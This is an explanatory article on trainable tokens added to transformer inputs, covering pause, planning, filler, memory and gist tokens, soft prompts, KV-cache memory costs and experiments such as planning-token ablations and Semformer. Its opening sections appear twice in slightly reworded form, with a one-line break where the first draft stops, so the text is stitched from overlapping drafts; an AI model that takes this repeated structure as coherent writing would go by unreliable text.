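# Trainable Tokens Added to Transformer Inputs as Extra Computation and Memory

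## What does an added token change in a transformer?

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Before the network processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Each token in the input usually stands for a bit of text, but the architecture doesn't require this. An added token is any input token that stands for no text. A developer can create one by adding a new token to the vocabulary, giving it its own vector, and training that vector. The developer can then put the token anywhere in the input.

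Researchers have added tokens to transformer inputs for several purposes. A planning token comes before a step of written-out reasoning and indicates what kind of step follows. A pause token has no content; it delays the model's output, which gives the model more positions to compute in. Filler tokens do the same with ordinary symbols, such as a row of dots, so they need no new vector. A memory token (a "register" in vision models) stores information for other positions, later layers or later stretches of text, while a gist token replaces a longer prompt. How a transformer computes largely determines what each kind of token could do, but experiments are needed to show whether any of them helps.

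### From tokens to a prediction

The model holds a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. A token's row is its embedding, and the length of the row is the model's hidden size. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), has a hidden size of 512, while many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have a hidden size of 4,096. The embedding carries no information about word order, so the model also encodes each token's position. The simplest scheme adds a second vector, which depends on the position, to the embedding.

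These vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer produces a new vector of the same length, called the hidden state, at every position. The two main parts of a layer are self-attention, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward network, which then transforms each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it.

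Self-attention works with three vectors per position, which the model gets by multiplying the hidden state by three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the model takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. A softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

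$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\underset{j\le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares attention to a memory with addresses, in which the query is a request, the keys are the addresses, and the values are the contents. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

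The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask. It stops a position from drawing on anything to its right, and it settles a good deal about added tokens. A token at the very front of the input can influence everything after it, but it cannot take in any information about the input. A token at the end can take in all of it. (Some transformers, called encoders, have no mask, and there every position can draw on every other.)

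After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by an output matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats. The other positions also produce predictions, but generation doesn't use them. This makes a pause token easy to implement, since the software only has to ignore the predictions made before the last pause.

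In training, the model predicts each token of real text from the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss at a position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of that average, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In a later chapter draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) distinguish pretraining, which trains the model this way on enormous collections of text, from fine-tuning, which continues training some or all of the weights on new data.

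Methods differ on whether the model learns to predict the added tokens. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) dropped from the loss every position where the next token was a pause token, a practice known as loss masking, because learning where the pauses fall would have been a distraction. The model has to generate planning tokens itself, so in *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) kept them in the loss along with the words of each reasoning step.

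### More width, the same depth

Given an input of $K=20$ tokens, a model with $L=32$ layers computes 20 hidden states in each layer, 640 in all, before it predicts token 21. Appending $M=10$ pause tokens and taking the prediction from the last one raises this to 30 hidden states in each layer, 960 in all. Goyal and colleagues describe this as an increase in computational width, the number of positions that a layer processes in parallel before an output, from $K$ to $K+M$. Computational depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another, stays at $L$ if each layer counts as one operation.

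Adding ten pause tokens in a row doesn't give a transformer ten more sequential steps. A hidden state in layer 5 is computed only from hidden states in layer 4, at its own position and at positions to its left. In a 32-layer model, any chain of dependence from the input to the prediction therefore has 32 links, however many pause tokens it passes through. Within a layer, as Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, self-attention connects all positions with a constant number of sequential operations. Pause tokens let the model compute more things at once, but a computation that needs the result of another still has to happen in a higher layer.

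Pause tokens are fast because every one is known before the model produces any output, so the model can process them all together with the prompt in a single parallel pass. They still add arithmetic. In the example, the number of hidden states rises by half, and the number of query–key comparisons per head and layer rises from 210 to 465, because attention computation grows with the square of the sequence length. At lengths this short, the comparisons are a tiny part of the total computation.

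Goyal and colleagues suggest that the additional width could help a model with tasks such as reading comprehension. With more positions per layer, attention could pick out more parts of a passage separately, and higher layers could combine what the lower ones had extracted. This was speculation, though they supported it with a theorem about tasks that consist of many independent computations. All ten pause tokens start from the same embedding, so the model can only give them different work based on their positions. Pause tokens add parallel computation using the model's existing weights, whereas additional attention heads would need new weight matrices.

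Chain of thought, in which the model writes out reasoning steps before it answers, also increases the depth of the computation. The model runs all 32 layers to produce each written token, then feeds that token back into the first layer to produce the next one. Goyal and colleagues count roughly $M\cdot L$ sequential operations for an answer that follows $M$ such tokens, where $L$ is the number of layers. For ten tokens and 32 layers, that is about 320, compared with 32 for ten pause tokens. A written token carries at most 17 bits, since it is a single choice from a vocabulary of 128,256, but it passes information from the last layer back to the first, which pause tokens cannot do.

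This depth takes time, because the model cannot start on the second reasoning token until it has finished the first. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, describe padding tokens, the blank tokens that complexity theory uses to model pause and filler tokens, as a chain of thought in which every token has to be a blank. The model can then process the tokens in parallel, but it cannot feed its outputs back in as input. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, likewise describe pause tokens as more efficient than chain of thought but strictly less expressive, although they let a transformer of fixed depth compute functions that it otherwise could not. Merrill and Sabharwal also study running a block of layers repeatedly, which adds depth without generating any text. In their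 set-up, padding controls the width and looping controls the depth, and neither adds a parameter.

An important difference among added tokens is whether their identity depends on the model's own earlier output. A pause token's identity doesn't, whereas the model selects a planning token from several options after running through all its layers, then computes the next step with that choice as part of its input. A planning token is therefore a very short piece of chain of thought, and it adds some depth as well as an extra position. Experiments on planning tokens are harder to interpret than those on pause tokens because a gain could come from the extra position or from the choice.

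### Where the benefit can come from

A new token adds one row to the embedding table, with as many parameters as the model's hidden size. In the 1-billion-parameter model that Goyal and colleagues trained, the row had 1,024 parameters, about a millionth of the model, and all copies of the pause token shared them. Planning tokens also need rows in the output matrix so that the model can generate them, and several types of plan need several tokens. Even so, Wang and colleagues added less than 0.001% to the parameters of their models.

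A pause token's embedding is the same 1,024 numbers for every question, so it holds no information about the particular question and can't store much about mathematics or the world. If pause tokens help, most of the benefit has to come from the additional positions or from changes to the other weights during training. When Goyal and colleagues put pauses into the pretraining text, every weight in the model could adapt to them, so a better score afterwards could reflect computation at the pauses or simply better weights. Separating the two requires a control, such as running the pause-trained model without pauses.

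I would not lean on the parameter count alone, however.

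## What does an added token change in a transformer?

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Before the network processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Each input token usually stands for a bit of text, but the architecture also allows tokens that stand for no text, which are called added tokens. A developer can add such a token to the vocabulary, give it its own vector, let training adjust that vector, and put the token anywhere in the input.

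Researchers have used added tokens for several purposes. A planning token comes before a step of written-out reasoning and indicates what kind of step follows. A pause token has no content; it delays the model's output, which gives the model more positions to compute in. Filler tokens do the same with ordinary symbols, such as a row of dots, and need no new vector. A memory token (a "register" in vision models) stores information for other positions, later layers or later stretches of text, while a gist token replaces a longer prompt. Only experiments can show whether any of these tokens help, but the way a transformer computes largely determines what each kind could do.

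### From tokens to a prediction

The model stores a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. A token's row is its embedding. The length of the row is the model's hidden size, which is 512 in the original transformer from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) and 4,096 in many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The embedding carries no information about word order, so the model also encodes each token's position. The simplest scheme adds a second vector that depends on the position.

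These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer produces a new vector of the same length, called the hidden state, at every position. A layer has two main parts. Self-attention moves information between positions, and a feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Both parts add their output to the existing vector.

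Self-attention works with three vectors per position, which the model gets by multiplying the hidden state by three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the model takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. A softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

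$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\underset{j\le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares attention to a memory with addresses, in which the query is a request, the keys are the addresses, and the values are the contents. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices.

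The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask. It stops a position from drawing on anything to its right, and it settles a good deal about added tokens. A token at the very front of the input can influence everything after it, but it cannot take in any information about the input. A token at the end can take in all of it. (Transformers of the encoder type have no mask, and there every position can draw on every other.)

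After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by an output matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the process. The other positions also produce predictions, but generation doesn't use them. This makes a pause token easy to implement, since the software just ignores the predictions until it reaches the last pause.

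In training, the model receives real text and predicts each token from the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss at a position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of that average, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) distinguish pretraining, which trains a model to predict the next token on enormous collections of text, from fine-tuning, which continues training some or all of the weights on new data.

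Added tokens differ in whether the model is trained to predict them. For pause tokens, *Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used loss masking to exclude from the loss every position where the next token was a pause, because learning where the pauses fall would only have been a distraction. The model has to generate planning tokens itself, so *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens* (Wang, Caccia and colleagues, 2023) kept them in the loss along with the words of each reasoning step.

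### More width, the same depth

Suppose an input has $K=20$ tokens and the model has $L=32$ layers. Before it predicts token 21, the model computes 20 hidden states in each layer, 640 in all. If we append $M=10$ pause tokens and take the prediction from the last one, the model computes 30 hidden states in each layer, 960 in all. Goyal and colleagues describe this as increasing the computational width from $K$ to $K+M$, where width is the number of positions that a layer processes in parallel before an output. Computational depth, the number of operations that must run in sequence, stays at $L$ if a whole layer counts as one operation.

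Pause tokens let a transformer compute more things in parallel, but they don't increase the number of sequential steps it can take. A hidden state in layer 5 is computed only from hidden states in layer 4, at its own position and at positions to its left. In a 32-layer model, any chain of dependence from the input to the prediction therefore reaches the top layer after 32 links, however many pause tokens it passes through. Within a layer, as Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, self-attention connects all positions with a constant number of sequential operations. If one computation needs the result of another, it still has to happen in a higher layer.

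Pause tokens are fast because their positions are known before the model produces any output, which lets the model process them all with the prompt in a single parallel pass. They still add arithmetic: in the example, the number of hidden states rises by half, and the number of query–key comparisons per head and layer rises from 210 to 465, because comparisons grow with the square of the length. At lengths this short, the comparisons are a tiny part of the total work.

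Goyal and colleagues suggest that a model might use the additional width for reading comprehension, for example. With more positions per layer, attention could pick out more parts of a passage separately, and higher layers could combine what the lower ones had extracted. This was speculation, though they backed it with a theorem about tasks that consist of many independent computations. All ten pauses start from the same embedding, so the model can only use their positions to give them different work. More attention heads would also add parallel computation, but each head brings new weight matrices, whereas pause tokens reuse the model's existing weights.

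Chain of thought, in which the model writes out reasoning steps before it answers, also increases the depth of the computation. Each written token is computed through all 32 layers and then fed back into the first layer as input for the next token. Goyal and colleagues count roughly $M\cdot L$ sequential operations behind an answer that follows $M$ such tokens in a model with $L$ layers. With 32 layers, ten written tokens give about 320 sequential operations, while ten pause tokens give 32. Pause tokens provide no path from the last layer back to the first. Written tokens do, though each carries at most 17 bits because it is a single choice from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

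This depth takes time because the model must finish each reasoning token before it can start the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, study padding tokens, the blank tokens that represent pause and filler tokens in complexity theory. They describe padding as a chain of thought in which every token must be blank, so the model can process the tokens in parallel but loses the feedback from generated ones. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, also find pause tokens more efficient than chain of thought but strictly less expressive, although they let some classes of transformer compute functions they otherwise couldn't. Merrill and Sabharwal also study looping, which adds depth without generating text by running a block of layers repeatedly. In their setup, padding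 controls the width and looping controls the depth, and neither adds parameters.

Added tokens differ in whether their identity depends on the model's own earlier output. A pause token's identity doesn't, but a planning token is one of several that the model selects from after running through all its layers. The model then computes the next step with that choice as part of its input. A planning token is therefore a very short piece of chain of thought, and it adds some depth along with the position. Experiments on planning tokens are harder to interpret than experiments on pause tokens because a gain could come from the extra position or from the choice.

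### Where the benefit can come from

A new token adds one row to the embedding table, so the number of added parameters equals the hidden size. In Goyal and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, this was 1,024 parameters, about a millionth of the model, and all copies of the pause token shared them. Planning tokens also need rows in the output matrix so that the model can generate them, and a scheme with several types of plan needs several tokens. Even so, Wang and colleagues increased their models' parameter counts by less than 0.001%.

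A vector of 1,024 numbers can't store much about mathematics or the world, and because it is the same for every question, it holds no information about the particular question. If pause tokens help, most of the benefit has to come from the additional positions or from what training did to all the other weights. When Goyal and colleagues put pauses into the pretraining text, training could adapt every weight in the model to them, so a better score afterwards could come from computation at the pauses or from better weights. Separating the two requires a control, such as running the pause-trained model without pauses.

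Although an added token has few parameters, experiments with soft prompts show that a single learned vector can have a large effect on a big model's behavior.

### Soft prompts and prefix tuning

A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors, matching no words, that a developer tunes for one task and places before the embeddings of every input. The vectors hold the task information, and the rest of the model stays unchanged. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tried this on T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion parameters. They trained only the prompt vectors, running gradient descent for 30,000 steps. For the largest model, a prompt of five vectors has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 parameters per task.

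On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning in the smaller models but caught up with it at 11 billion parameters. Most model sizes needed more than one vector, with only marginal gains beyond 20, but the largest did well with just one, so a vector of 4,096 numbers was enough to switch it to a task. Presumably the model already had most of the ability, and the vector only had to select it.

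Learning a soft prompt has an advantage over writing instructions because its vectors can take any value in the embedding space, while a written prompt has to use existing rows of the embedding table. Gradient descent can search that space directly, using as many labeled examples as the developer has. This made a big difference in 2021, when a prompt-tuned T5 outscored GPT-3 with written prompts, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the T5. That comparison is now out of date because later models get much more training in following instructions.

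*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), which appeared a few months earlier, goes further and supplies learned vectors at every layer. At the prefix positions, the model takes the hidden states, including keys and values, from a trained matrix instead of computing them, and later positions attend to them as "virtual tokens". On GPT-2, training a prefix with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model matched full fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences. On BART, prefix tuning did worse than full fine-tuning at summarizing news articles, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Raising the trainable share to 2% brought the score to 36.05.

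Soft prompts and pause tokens are both learned vectors in the input, but they work in almost opposite ways. In a model with a causal mask, a soft prompt at the front cannot attend to the text after it, so its hidden states are the same for every question, and anything it contributes comes from its learned content. A pause token placed after the question has almost no content of its own, so anything it contributes at that position comes from computing on the question. The distinction is less clear in T5, because its encoder has no causal mask and the soft prompt's positions can also attend to the input.

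Soft prompts also have limits. Wang and colleagues tried prompt tuning and prefix tuning alone for multi-step reasoning and found that a reasonable number of vectors had too little capacity. They compared these methods with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices alongside the existing weights. Matching LoRA's number of trainable parameters would have required about 3,000 soft tokens and an unreasonable amount of time and memory. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to such methods, reports that soft prompts need very few parameters but slow the model down in use, because every vector takes up a position in every input.

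### What a position costs in memory

To generate a token, the model needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Under the causal mask these never change when a new token arrives, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. The store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. For each token it takes up

$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

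where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers. That gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, the figure that also appears in *KV-LTM* (2026).

The keys and values of a pause token take exactly as much memory as those of a word. Ten pause tokens take 1.3 MB and a soft prompt of 100 vectors takes 13.1 MB, both small compared with the model's weights, which take about 16 GB. Under the causal mask, a soft prompt at the start of the input has the same keys and values for every user, so a server can store one copy for all of them, as the design in *KV-LTM* does with a fixed set of instructions. A pause token's keys and values depend on the question before it, so each conversation needs its own copy.

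The cache takes up much more memory when inputs are long. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, trace the growth of context windows from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then 1 million and even 10 million. At 128,000 tokens, the cache of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 16.8 GB according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), about as much as the weights. At 1 million it would take up 131 GB, more than the 80 GB on an Nvidia H100 processor. Tokens that replace others are appealing because they could shrink the cache. If ten gist tokens could replace a 500-token prompt, that prompt's share of the cache would fall from 65.5 MB to 1.3 MB.

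The memory needed per token varies a great deal with the architecture. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) calculates that Vicuna-7B, an older model with 32 key-value heads, needs 524,288 bytes per token. Llama-3.1-8B, which is of similar size, needs a quarter of that because several query heads share each key-value head. DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed vector per layer instead of full keys and values. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) reports that this reduces memory by a factor of 57, from 65,536 bytes per token per layer to 1,152.

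In some newer models, only some layers use full attention and add to the cache. Qwen3.6-27B has 16 such layers out of 64, so each token adds 65,536 bytes by the calculation in *Minima-KV* (2026), half the figure for the much smaller Llama. The other 48 layers pass a fixed-size state along the sequence. The argument that extra positions leave depth unchanged assumes attention in every layer, so it may not hold for the fixed-state layers.

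Placement, origin and effect on the cache differ from one kind of added token to the next:

| Kind | Where it stands | Does the model generate it? | Effect on the KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning token | Before each reasoning step | Yes | Adds |
| Pause token | Usually between the prompt and the answer; at random places in pretraining text | No | Adds |
| Filler token | Usually between the question and the answer | Usually not | Adds |
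| Padding token (theory) | After the input | No | Would add |
| Memory token | At the start or end of a text or segment | No | Adds a little; shrinks the total if the model can then drop earlier segments |
| Gist token | After the prompt that it replaces | No | Shrinks, once the software discards the prompt's keys and values |
| Soft prompt | Before every input | No | Adds; users can share one copy under a causal mask |

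## Do planning tokens help because they carry a plan or because they add positions?

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of a plan from that of extra positions by comparing tokens that each stand for a kind of step with a single token, repeated at every step, that stands for nothing in particular. In the smallest of their three models, the repeated token produced almost all of the gain. In the two larger models, marking the kind of step seemed to help too, but some of the differences were small enough that chance could explain them. Results from later methods, which train the tokens much more, are stronger evidence that content matters.

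### From a worked solution to planning tokens

The idea of choosing an operation before writing the step slightly predates learned planning tokens. In *Interpretable Math Word Problem Solution Generation via Step-by-step Planning*, a system predicts the next math operation from the problem and the steps so far, then prompts a language model with that operation to write the step. Wang and colleagues dropped the separate predictor and had the language model predict the kind of step itself.

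Their method needs problems that come with written solutions. They cut each solution at the line breaks, so that every line counts as one step, and then sort the steps into classes. They tried three ways of sorting:

- Text matching finds the arithmetic operator in the step, which gives four classes: addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.
- K-Means, a standard clustering algorithm, works on one vector per step. To get the vector, they run the base model and average its final hidden states over the tokens of the step. K-Means then places a number of center points among these vectors and gives each step the class of the nearest center.
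- SQ-VAE, a variational autoencoder with soft quantization, starts from the same vectors but learns a more flexible grouping.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. In SQ-VAE, an encoder turns the step's vector into a list of scores $z$, one per class. A softmax converts the scores into weights $q$, and the network mixes the learned class vectors, which form the matrix $\Phi$, in those proportions:

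$$q=\mathrm{softmax}(z),\qquad \bar z=\Phi q$$

A decoder then tries to rebuild the step's vector from the mixture $\bar z$. Because all information about the step must pass through a few class weights, training favors classes that capture the main differences between steps. A second loss term keeps the scores close to a standard normal distribution. After training, each step gets the class with the largest weight.

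The researchers put the tokens for that class in front of the step and fine-tune the model on the result. For a problem $x$ with steps $r^1,\dots,r^S$ and answer $y$, the model learns to maximize

$$\log p(t^1,r^1,\dots,t^S,r^S,t^y,y\mid x)$$

where $t^i$ stands for the planning tokens of step $i$, and $t^y$ for a class reserved for the final answer. The clustering is only necessary in training. At inference the model reads the problem, generates planning tokens, writes a step, generates the next planning tokens, and so on. In statistical terms, the class of a step is a hidden variable, and the method amounts to one round of expectation-maximization: guess the hidden values, then fit the model as if the guesses were true.

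One of the paper's examples is a word problem about Wendi, who feeds each of her 20 chickens three cups of feed a day in three meals. The flock gets 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and the question is how many cups it needs in the final meal. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B added 15 and 25 to get 40, then divided by 20 chickens and answered 2. Each calculation is correct, but the second has nothing to do with the question. The model with arithmetic planning tokens produced this solution:

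| Planning tokens before the step | Step |
|---|---|
| Generic token, addition token | The flock has had 15 + 25 = 40 cups so far |
| Generic token, multiplication token | 20 chickens need 20 × 3 = 60 cups a day |
| Generic token, subtraction token | The final meal needs 60 − 40 = 20 cups |

The generic token is the same before every step, so it can only add a position. The other token depends on the class and has its own embedding. Wang and colleagues can vary the number of each kind, which gives them a control condition they call "General". In this condition, every step gets the same generic tokens, and the model has no class to choose. General uses as many tokens as the versions with classes, so it adds the same number of positions.

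A class token that picks one of five classes carries at most 2.3 bits of information, and the model still has to work out the numbers and wording of the step. With two tokens per step, the model also has to generate eight more tokens, one after another, for a four-step solution.

### Splitting the gain

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They used three sets of math problems: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and AQUA (multiple-choice algebra). The table shows average accuracy over the three sets, in percent, and the last two columns split the best method's gain.

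| Model | No planning tokens | General | Arithmetic | K-Means | SQ-VAE | Gain from identical tokens | Further gain from SQ-VAE classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 13.5 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 17.7 | 17.8 | +4.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1 | 27.7 | 27.8 | 28.8 | 29.4 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.0 | 32.8 | 27.4 | 34.0 | 34.3 | +1.8 | +1.5 |

An August 2024 revision of the paper adds StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. In that revision, the average gains split into +4.1 and +0.2 for Phi-1.5, +0.6 and +2.3 for the 7B model, and +1.5 and +1.7 for the 13B model, much the same pattern as before.

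Three models are too few to establish that small models need extra computation while larger ones can use a plan. The 13B model also gained more from identical tokens than the 7B model did, which doesn't fit a simple trend. The models differ in more than size. Phi-1.5 had different pretraining data, and the researchers fine-tuned all of its weights but used LoRA for the Llama models. Much of Phi's gain from identical tokens came from AQUA, where accuracy rose from 27.2% to 35.4%, compared with a rise from 12.5% to 15.4% on GSM8K.

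The differences between General and SQ-VAE are also small in absolute terms. Wang and colleagues tested on 1,000 questions each from GSM8K and MATH, and on AQUA's test set of 254. With SQ-VAE classes, the 7B model answered about 15 more questions correctly on GSM8K, 3 more on MATH and 9 more on AQUA than it did with General. They report one score per setting, with no repeated runs or error bars, and a different random seed could easily change a score by that much. However, SQ-VAE beat General in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, which would be surprising if the classes had no effect.

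The choice of token count makes this comparison weaker than it looks. The main results in the revised paper list six planning tokens per step behind the 7B model's 40.0% on GSM8K, but the ablation gives 40.0% for two tokens and 38.8% for six:

| Tokens per step | General | Arithmetic | K-Means | SQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| 6 | 38.5 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 38.1 | 38.2 |

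For this model and dataset, every score in the main results equals that method's best score in the ablation. The main results therefore seem to use six tokens for General and K-Means but two for the other two methods. With equal numbers of tokens, SQ-VAE beats General by 2.1 points at two tokens and 0.3 at six, and scores slightly lower at ten. So classes helped mainly when there were few tokens. The ablation also gives little evidence that more positions improve reasoning, since going from two tokens to ten changed General's score by 0.4 points and lowered the other three methods' scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the longer sequence itself hurts performance.

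The number of classes affects accuracy about as much. With SQ-VAE, accuracy on GSM8K was 39.6% for three classes, 40.0% for five, 39.4% for seven and 38.9% for ten. K-Means did best with seven classes (39.9%), but with ten it fell to 36.7%, below the 38.2% of the model without planning tokens. Very fine classes are presumably hard to predict from the problem and the earlier steps.

Perhaps the best evidence that the model uses the class is that arithmetic tokens lowered the 13B model's average accuracy from 31.0% to 27.4%, even though they added positions just as the other tokens did. If only positions mattered, how the researchers labeled the steps would make little difference. The operator is a crude description of a step (doubling a quantity can be an addition or a multiplication), and committing to it early may mislead the model. Still, the same tokens helped the 7B model slightly, so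 the drop in the 13B model may also be partly noise.

Even with perfect measurements, the split wouldn't fully separate the effect of a plan from that of extra computation. Identical tokens also mark where a step begins, which might help even if the model computes nothing useful at those positions. Learning to predict the class of the next step is also an additional training task, which could improve the model's weights even if the model ignored the token at inference. A more direct test would be to force the wrong class at inference and check whether the model writes a different kind of step, which would mean that the token steers it.

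### What changes in the solutions

Some of the paper's analyses are consistent with the tokens carrying a plan. On both GSM8K and AQUA, SQ-VAE tokens helped most on problems whose reference solutions have many steps. On GSM8K problems with short solutions, they did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. This pattern would be expected if the tokens guide the model through long solutions, but longer solutions also contain more planning tokens and therefore more added positions.

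Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to sort the mistakes on AQUA into five types. The largest change was in misread information from the question, such as using the wrong speed for part of a journey, which fell from 55 cases without planning tokens to 42 with SQ-VAE planning tokens. Calculation errors went from 48 to 44, illogical steps from 48 to 50, and misunderstood questions from 17 to 21, while wrong uses of mathematical knowledge stayed at 4. It isn't obvious why a token that marks the kind of step should help the model copy numbers correctly. Extra positions from which the model can attend to the question would explain the improvement about as well as a plan would.

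The classes are related to the text of the steps, since a simple classifier could learn to predict a step's class from its wording. It did better with SQ-VAE classes than with K-Means classes. On the GSM8K test set, the fine-tuned model also generated each of the five SQ-VAE tokens about as often as the autoencoder assigned it, but the model could still have picked the wrong token for a given step.

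The evidence from attention weights is weaker. The researchers looked for the attention head whose weights differed most between planning tokens and ordinary tokens, and assumed it was the one most involved in planning. But some head will always have the largest difference, and a high attention weight doesn't show what the model does with the information.

### Giving extra positions something to predict

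*Semformer* (Yin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison with far larger differences. It inserts a few learned tokens, which it calls planning tokens, between the prompt and the answer. The model doesn't generate these tokens or choose among them, so they are closer to pause tokens with an additional training target.

That target is a summary of the answer. During training, an autoencoder reads the whole answer and compresses it into $k$ short vectors $z_1,\dots,z_k$, as many as there are inserted tokens. The language model can't see the answer at those positions, but it has to predict the vectors from its hidden states there. If $h_i$ is the hidden state at inserted token $i$ and $f$ is a learned linear map, the additional loss is

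$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert z_i-f(h_i)\rVert^2$$

The full training loss is the sum of this term, the next-token loss (which excludes the inserted tokens), and the autoencoder's loss for reconstructing the answer. At inference, the model runs with the $k$ tokens in place but without the autoencoder.

The test was a path-finding puzzle in which $d$ paths of equal length start from a central node. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the start node and an end node, and has to write out the path that joins them. Only the first move is hard, because after that the model can follow the single connection out of each node. In ordinary training, the model always sees the correct previous node, so it learns to follow connections but not to look ahead. It therefore guesses the first move and is right with probability $1/d$.

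With four inserted tokens, and GPT-2 Large as the base model, Yin and colleagues got these accuracies in percent:

| Puzzle | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Tokens trained to predict which nodes are in the answer | Semformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 paths of 20 nodes | 20.1 | 20.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 10 paths of 20 nodes | 10.1 | 9.7 | 85.3 | 99.6 |
| 20 paths of 10 nodes | 4.9 | 4.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

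Pause tokens did no better than guessing on the puzzle, while the same number of Semformer's planning tokens, which had a better training target, nearly solved it. Extra positions alone were therefore not enough here. Attention patterns are consistent with this, since Semformer's tokens attended to the paths leading to the answer and the pause tokens didn't. Accuracy also depended heavily on the quality of the target, and fell to chance when the target vectors came from the language model itself instead of a separate autoencoder. The number of inserted tokens had little effect on final accuracy.

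The skill transferred poorly to puzzles with more paths. A Semformer model trained on 20 paths of 10 nodes scored 60.2% when tested with 21 paths and 2.8% with 25. Semformer didn't learn the puzzle at all with 10 paths of 40 nodes, though that experiment used a different base model to fit the longer input.

It's less clear that the inserted tokens are necessary. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict several future tokens at once, without adding tokens to the input. On puzzles with two paths of five nodes, models that predicted two tokens ahead averaged 100% accuracy over three runs with half a million training examples, while models trained on ordinary next-token prediction stayed at 50%. Huang, Zhou and colleagues argue that predicting further ahead teaches the model to start from the end node and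 work backward. At inference, their models generate one token at a time as usual.

Yin and colleagues also tested multi-token prediction, but it solved only the puzzle with 20 paths of 5 nodes, so it may not scale to long paths as easily. Still, at least for short paths, a training target that makes the model look ahead is enough to solve the puzzle without extra positions.

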